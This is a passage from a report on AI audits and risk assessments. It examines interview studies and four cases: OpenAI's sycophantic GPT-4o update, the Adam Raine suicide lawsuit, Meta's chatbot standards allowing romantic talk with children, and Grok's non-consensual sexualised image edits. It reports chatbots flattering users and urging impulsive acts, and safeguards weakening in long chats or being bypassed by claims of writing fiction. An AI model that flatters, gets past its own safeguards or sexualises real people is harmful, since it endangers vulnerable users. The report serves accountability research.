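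Published reports seldom reveal how auditors negotiate with clients, so researchers have asked them. Most of this research predates the first DSA audits or took place at about the same time:

| Study | People asked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Survey of 152 people in or near AI auditing; 10 interviews | Very few considered existing regulation of AI audits sufficient |
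| Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* | 34 interviews in seven countries | Ambiguous standards, missing data, short-staffed clients, and little reporting to anyone outside the client |
| Ojewale and colleagues (2024), *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* | 35 interviews with audit practitioners | Tools for evaluating a model exist, but auditors need more help with discovering harms and acting on results |
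| Groves and colleagues (2024) | 16 interviews about New York's law | Trouble getting data from employers and vendors; disagreement about who is a legitimate auditor |

These samples are small, and people who agree to talk about AI auditing probably care about it more than average. The studies can show that a problem exists, but not what share of audits it affects. They agree more clearly on access and standards than on pressure from clients, which is unsurprising because an auditor who softened a report is unlikely to admit it. The measured difference between auditors' readings and back-checks in Gujarat is much better evidence about client pressure.

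Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez also found that auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, partly because regulators emphasised technical risks, and that they seldom involved the people affected. An auditor with that focus might test thoroughly whether Juniper treats boys and girls alike but never ask a teenager or a psychiatrist what else could go wrong.

### Failures of law, access, method and incentive

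Better auditors would not have prevented every failure in these records, because some of them had causes outside the audit:

| Source of failure | Example | Could a more careful auditor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Employers in New York decide for themselves whether they are covered | No, because many employers never hire an auditor |
| Access | X treated some evidence as privileged; New York employers and vendors held back data | Partly, by reporting the gap and refusing a favourable conclusion |
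| Method | EY gave no accuracy figure for YouTube's recognition of minors; PwC tested the controls Facebook had described | Yes, by testing outcomes and publishing the numbers |
| Incentive | X replaced a critical auditor with one whose industry group advises against judging matters under investigation | No, because the company can hire someone else |

The causes also reinforce each other. The DSA gives auditors a strong right to data, but that right is of little use to an auditor who has no agreed test to run on the data, or who worries that a demanding request will lose them next year's contract. Albert points out that BDO's membership of the industry group made its silence on the investigated articles predictable. This does not prove that X chose BDO because it wanted a lenient auditor, since companies change firms for many reasons.

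### What the audits improved

A European Commission official viewed the first round of DSA audits more favourably, telling MLex that auditors had worked diligently, that the round was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting their failings. The record partly supports this. X repaired its contact page within weeks and rewrote some of its explanations to users. It also finished its 2024 risk assessment on time, after missing the 2023 deadline.

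Risk assessments have also become more specific. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with the Commission's guidelines, which few did a year earlier. Snapchat added risks concerning children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. The guidelines and the threat of fines probably caused much of this change, and the auditors' contribution is hard to separate from theirs. But audits did give outsiders information to compare from year to year, including benchmarks that companies had previously kept private.

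Nobody has measured whether users of audited platforms were harmed less, or whether New York employers discriminated less after an audit, so there is no outcome data comparable to the pollution readings from Gujarat. Most of the documented improvements are in procedures, paperwork and the list of risks, which are also what most of the auditors examined.

After the December 2025 fine, X agreed to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan* states that an independent auditor will check these changes and that X must fully carry out any audit recommendations. In an ordinary DSA audit, a company can decline a recommendation if it explains why, as X did in 2024.

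## Cases in which harm reached users despite an assessment

Published audits rarely show how a harmful product gets past a company's own review. More is known about four cases from 2025 and early 2026, because companies, litigants and journalists made internal details public. The cases concern an update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users, the death of Adam Raine, Meta's rules for its chatbots, and Grok's sexualised images of real people.

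The evidence in these cases includes admissions, allegations and findings. An admission is a company's statement against its own interest, and is usually reliable for the facts it covers. An allegation is one side's account, which a court may later reject. A finding is the conclusion of a court or regulator that has heard the evidence. Most of what is known about these cases comes from admissions, allegations and press reports.

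### The update that made ChatGPT flatter users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the chatbot's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

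The update had gone through several kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
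| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behavior, discouraged flattery. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good scores and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

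The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win users' approval would tend to do well.

A routine process check would probably have passed the update, since the reviews took place and somebody weighed the results. A more thorough process auditor could have found the gap without testing ChatGPT, by listing every behaviour that the Model Spec discourages and asking which launch test covers each one. The list would have shown that no test covered flattery. The auditor might also have noticed that a tester's doubts could not block a launch unless numbers supported them.

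Only an outcome check could have shown how much worse the flattery had become. Between the final build and the release, testers would have had a short time to compare how much the old and new versions praised the same poor plan. An audit every two years would almost certainly have missed a version that lasted less than a week.

A rule requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification might not have helped either. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, so it probably would not have classed it as substantial, although OpenAI has since concluded in its own account that no launch is small.

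OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when nobody can measure them precisely, and to add tests for flattery. Its account is credible because it embarrasses the company. But it includes no scores or testers' notes and does not identify who made the decision, so readers cannot judge how clear the warning was.

### Adam Raine and the record of his conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months, he told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so it played no part in his death, though he was using an earlier version of the same model.

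Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the parents amended the complaint in October to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November.

| Question | What the family alleges | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's systems detect the danger? | They flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm | In general, its classifiers have sometimes underestimated how severe a message is |
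| How did ChatGPT respond? | It discussed methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Had OpenAI tested the model properly? | It squeezed months of safety testing into a week and relied on single questions | GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release |
| What caused the death? | Design choices that fostered dependence and kept him talking | Not ChatGPT; he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it |

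The most detailed figures come from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

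The complaint also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. By then he had discussed the same method dozens of times. If the figure is right, a classifier that judged each item separately, as Juniper's filter did, missed a risk that was clear from the earlier conversations.

An auditor would need the original logs to check these figures. The complaint describes the scores as a real-time record, but running old messages through the same classifier after a death can also produce scores. This matters because only scores that existed at the time could have prompted anyone to act.

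OpenAI's main factual reply in its filing is that ChatGPT pointed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times; OpenAI also states there that he said people he had turned to ignored him (Carrier Management, 2025). The family accepts in its lawsuit that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him a hotline number, but alleges that he got past the warnings with harmless-sounding explanations, such as that he was "building a character".

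Both accounts of the replies could be accurate. A chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and harmful information in the next, and an audit that counted referrals would record more than 100 successes. The family's complaint states that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but that count presumably includes replies urging him to call a suicide hotline. An auditor would have to read the replies in order and judge what each one did.

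OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal and said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively. In a December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what became public.

### What the tests of GPT-4o could not detect

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. This weakness bears directly on OpenAI's testing, but the post does not discuss Adam's case or state when OpenAI learned of the problem.

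The complaint connects this admission to two test scores. It cites OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, published earlier that month, as evidence that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests. In tests with several rounds of conversation, GPT-4o scored 73.5%, failing about one test in four. The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

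OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o passed its mental health tests and the family's claim that those tests missed the danger could therefore both be true. A process auditor who asked for the test report would have seen a perfect score, and could have discovered the problem only by asking how many messages each test contained or by running longer conversations.

Later figures show how much a set of launch tests can leave out. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance and ran them on the model it had already released:

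| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Scores on the two new tests improved far more than scores on the older one. Part of the gain may come from engineers working towards tests they had just written, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. Even so, the company had released a model that scored 27% on its mental health test a few weeks later. An outside auditor who reviewed only the August launch documents would not have seen that score.

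OpenAI took longer to change how it tests long conversations. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI then used changing, multi-turn tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. Its report on that model usefully discloses unexplained differences between test results and trials with real users. In May, more than eight months after the admission, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that builds up over time.

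### Rules, flags and the "misuse" defence

A process check might have found more in the Raine case than in the flattery case, because several of the disputed decisions were written down. The complaint alleges that OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm twice. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, it replaced outright refusal with an instruction that the model give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not leave the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

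The family presents both changes as a way to keep people talking. There is also a reasonable clinical argument for them, since a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected. OpenAI's August post states that the company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and the complaint quotes a rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. An auditor could confirm from dated documents what changed and when, but only tests of long conversations could show whether the model stayed supportive without becoming dangerous.

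The auditor could also have asked what happened after the system flagged a message. OpenAI said in an August post that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm other people. The post describes no similar review for self-harm, and OpenAI said it did not refer those cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The privacy concern is serious, but if 23 messages scored above 90% and no person saw them, a process auditor could have reported that before anyone was hurt.

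OpenAI's legal defence raises a different problem for risk assessments. The company attributes the death partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, and argues that he needed a parent's consent and should not have bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). It also relies on a clause in its terms that limits its liability, and on Section 230, a US law that largely shields online platforms from liability for content they host. It is uncertain whether Section 230 protects AI companies (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*).

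A court may accept some of these defences, but they would be a poor basis for a risk assessment. Teenagers ignore terms of service, and claiming that a question is for a story is one of the first things a tester would try. An assessment that covered only users who obeyed the terms would leave out foreseeable misuse and many of the people most likely to be harmed.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI so far

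On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with 11 other cases about ChatGPT (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). The Raine family had opposed this, while OpenAI supported it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, and barred new motions about evidence in the meantime.

In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman, who was by then in charge of the coordinated litigation, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these steps decides whose account of Adam's death is right.

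*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, and lawyers for individuals filed four more suits that they expect to join the California proceeding. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while releasing one model after another without enough testing.

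If these cases reach the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs' lawyers may see more than an auditor would under California's law. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined expect to review terabytes of stored data and question many witnesses under oath. But this kind of check begins only after someone has been hurt, can take years, and may end in a settlement that keeps the documents private.

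### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, listed which replies the people who built and trained Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

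According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and acknowledged that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

This case most clearly shows the weakness of an audit that checks only whether a company followed its policy. Suppose an auditor had sampled 300 chats with 14-year-olds and found that the chatbot flirted in 40 of them. If every flirtatious reply complied with the written standards, the auditor could truthfully have reported no violations. An automated grader instructed to apply those standards would have passed the same 40 chats.

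Anyone who compared the relevant pages with an outside benchmark, such as a child-protection guideline, would have seen this fault without testing the chatbot, because the fault was in the criteria. California's law now provides one such benchmark by requiring operators to take measures against chatbots simulating romantic interest in a child.

Meta's explanation also suggests that an auditor should request working instructions as well as general policies. The company maintained that its policies prohibited content that sexualised children. If so, its working instructions contradicted a general policy that would have satisfied most auditors. An auditor who saw only that policy would have learned little about the rules that shaped the chatbot's replies.

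An outcome check had already found the behaviour by April 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured but made some changes. The *Journal*'s tests showed what the chatbots could do, but not whether Meta had meant to allow any of it. The document partly resolved that question four months later.

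Within weeks of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report appeared. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study, so they did not accuse Meta of breaking the law.

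### Meta's plan to automate product risk reviews

Three months before the Reuters report, NPR had described Meta's plan to have AI perform up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, human reviewers had assessed most new features for privacy and other harms. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements to meet before launch. NPR reported that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex ones.

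For routine changes, an automated program applies the same rules every time and can free specialists to spend more time on difficult products. It could also keep a record of every answer and decision, which would help an outside auditor.

The questionnaire is the weak point of the automated review because a product team can describe only the risks it has noticed. PwC's assessments of Facebook had the same limitation, since they began from management's account of its own controls. Someone also has to decide which launches are low-risk before the program can handle them.

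People approved Meta's chatbot standards, according to the document, and there is no evidence that an automated review did. The case is therefore a poor argument for human review as such. But a program that correctly applied those standards would have repeated the mistake in every product it checked. An auditor of such a program should compare a random sample of its decisions, including decisions on launches the company had labelled low-risk, with those of independent experts.

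### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is available inside X and as a separate app. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit any posted picture with Grok, and many used it to put women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes without their consent. On 9 January 2026, X limited the public image feature to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

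Public reports had given the company earlier warnings. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes from photographs in public replies, usually showing the women in underwear or a bikini. In August, a reporter at *The Verge* found that Grok's new video tool produced topless images of Taylor Swift even though the reporter had not asked for nudity. These reports show that the hazard was foreseeable, but they do not show who inside the company discussed it before December.

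Researchers and journalists estimated the scale in different ways:

| Source | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | Analysed about 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Counted images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
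| *The New York Times* | Nine days | Estimated a share of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Classified a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children |

Differences in definition explain far more of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million than sampling error does. The *Times* counted images of women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center used a broader category. With 20,000 images in the sample, chance would move the Center's total by only about 30,000 either way. The Center did not examine the original pictures or users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of images that people made of themselves or with permission.

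The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers also had to judge age by appearance, which is unreliable for older teenagers. Even at 19,000, the harm is severe and on a large scale.

### Whether an assessment preceded the release

It is not publicly established whether X assessed the risks of the image-editing feature before releasing it. The Commission opened an investigation that covers this question on 26 January 2026, but opening an investigation does not mean it has found a breach.

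Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X reassessed the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, and whether it took appropriate steps to keep people in the UK from seeing intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom said in February that it was not investigating xAI over the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot.

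Data protection regulators have also opened cases. The UK's Information Commissioner announced investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. Two weeks later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began examining X's handling of Europeans' data, including whether it had done the impact assessment EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses. Three of the regulators involved are therefore asking for some version of this assessment.

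A process auditor could have asked for X's assessment before the release. If X had no assessment dated before late December, the auditor could have reported a failure without seeing any images. If X had one, the auditor could have checked whether it listed the editing of real people's pictures as a risk and linked that risk to a tested safeguard. A routine check of X's policies would have been less useful, because X already banned intimate images shared without consent.

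Testing the feature would also have been simple and legal, because testers could upload photographs of consenting adults, such as themselves, and ask Grok to put them in revealing clothes. During ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 user requests for Grok to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. At that rate, ten test requests would have had about a 90% chance of producing at least one such image.

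Reuters used this method to check X's new restrictions. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, and told Grok that the people pictured did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting fewer such images, so the restrictions had an effect there but left open the route the reporters tested. An auditor who confirmed only that X had installed the new block on the public account would have missed that open route.

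### How far four failures can be generalised

These four cases became known because something went badly wrong. Outsiders seldom hear about it when an assessment leads a company to fix or cancel a product, so the cases cannot show how often assessments succeed. A lack of scandal does not show that a review worked either. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and those that caused no scandal could still have included a milder increase in flattery that passed the same tests unnoticed.

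The cases also do not show that an audit would have changed a decision. OpenAI's own testers raised doubts, and the company launched anyway. At Meta, the staff responsible for raising objections had approved the rules. A critical outside report might have had more influence, or the company might have disputed it, as Google did with Common Sense Media's findings.

There is some evidence that publicity changes companies' decisions. Meta deleted the passages after a reporter's questions, and X restricted Grok within two weeks of the first wave of complaints. But both companies were responding to public anger about harm that had already happened, and a confidential audit before launch would not have caused that anger.

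A regulator could learn more by collecting every risk assessment that a group of companies wrote in a year, including those for products that never launched. For each one, the company would record what it planned before the review, what the auditor found and what it changed as a result. Comparing those records with later complaints and tests would give the first estimate of how often an assessment prevents harm.
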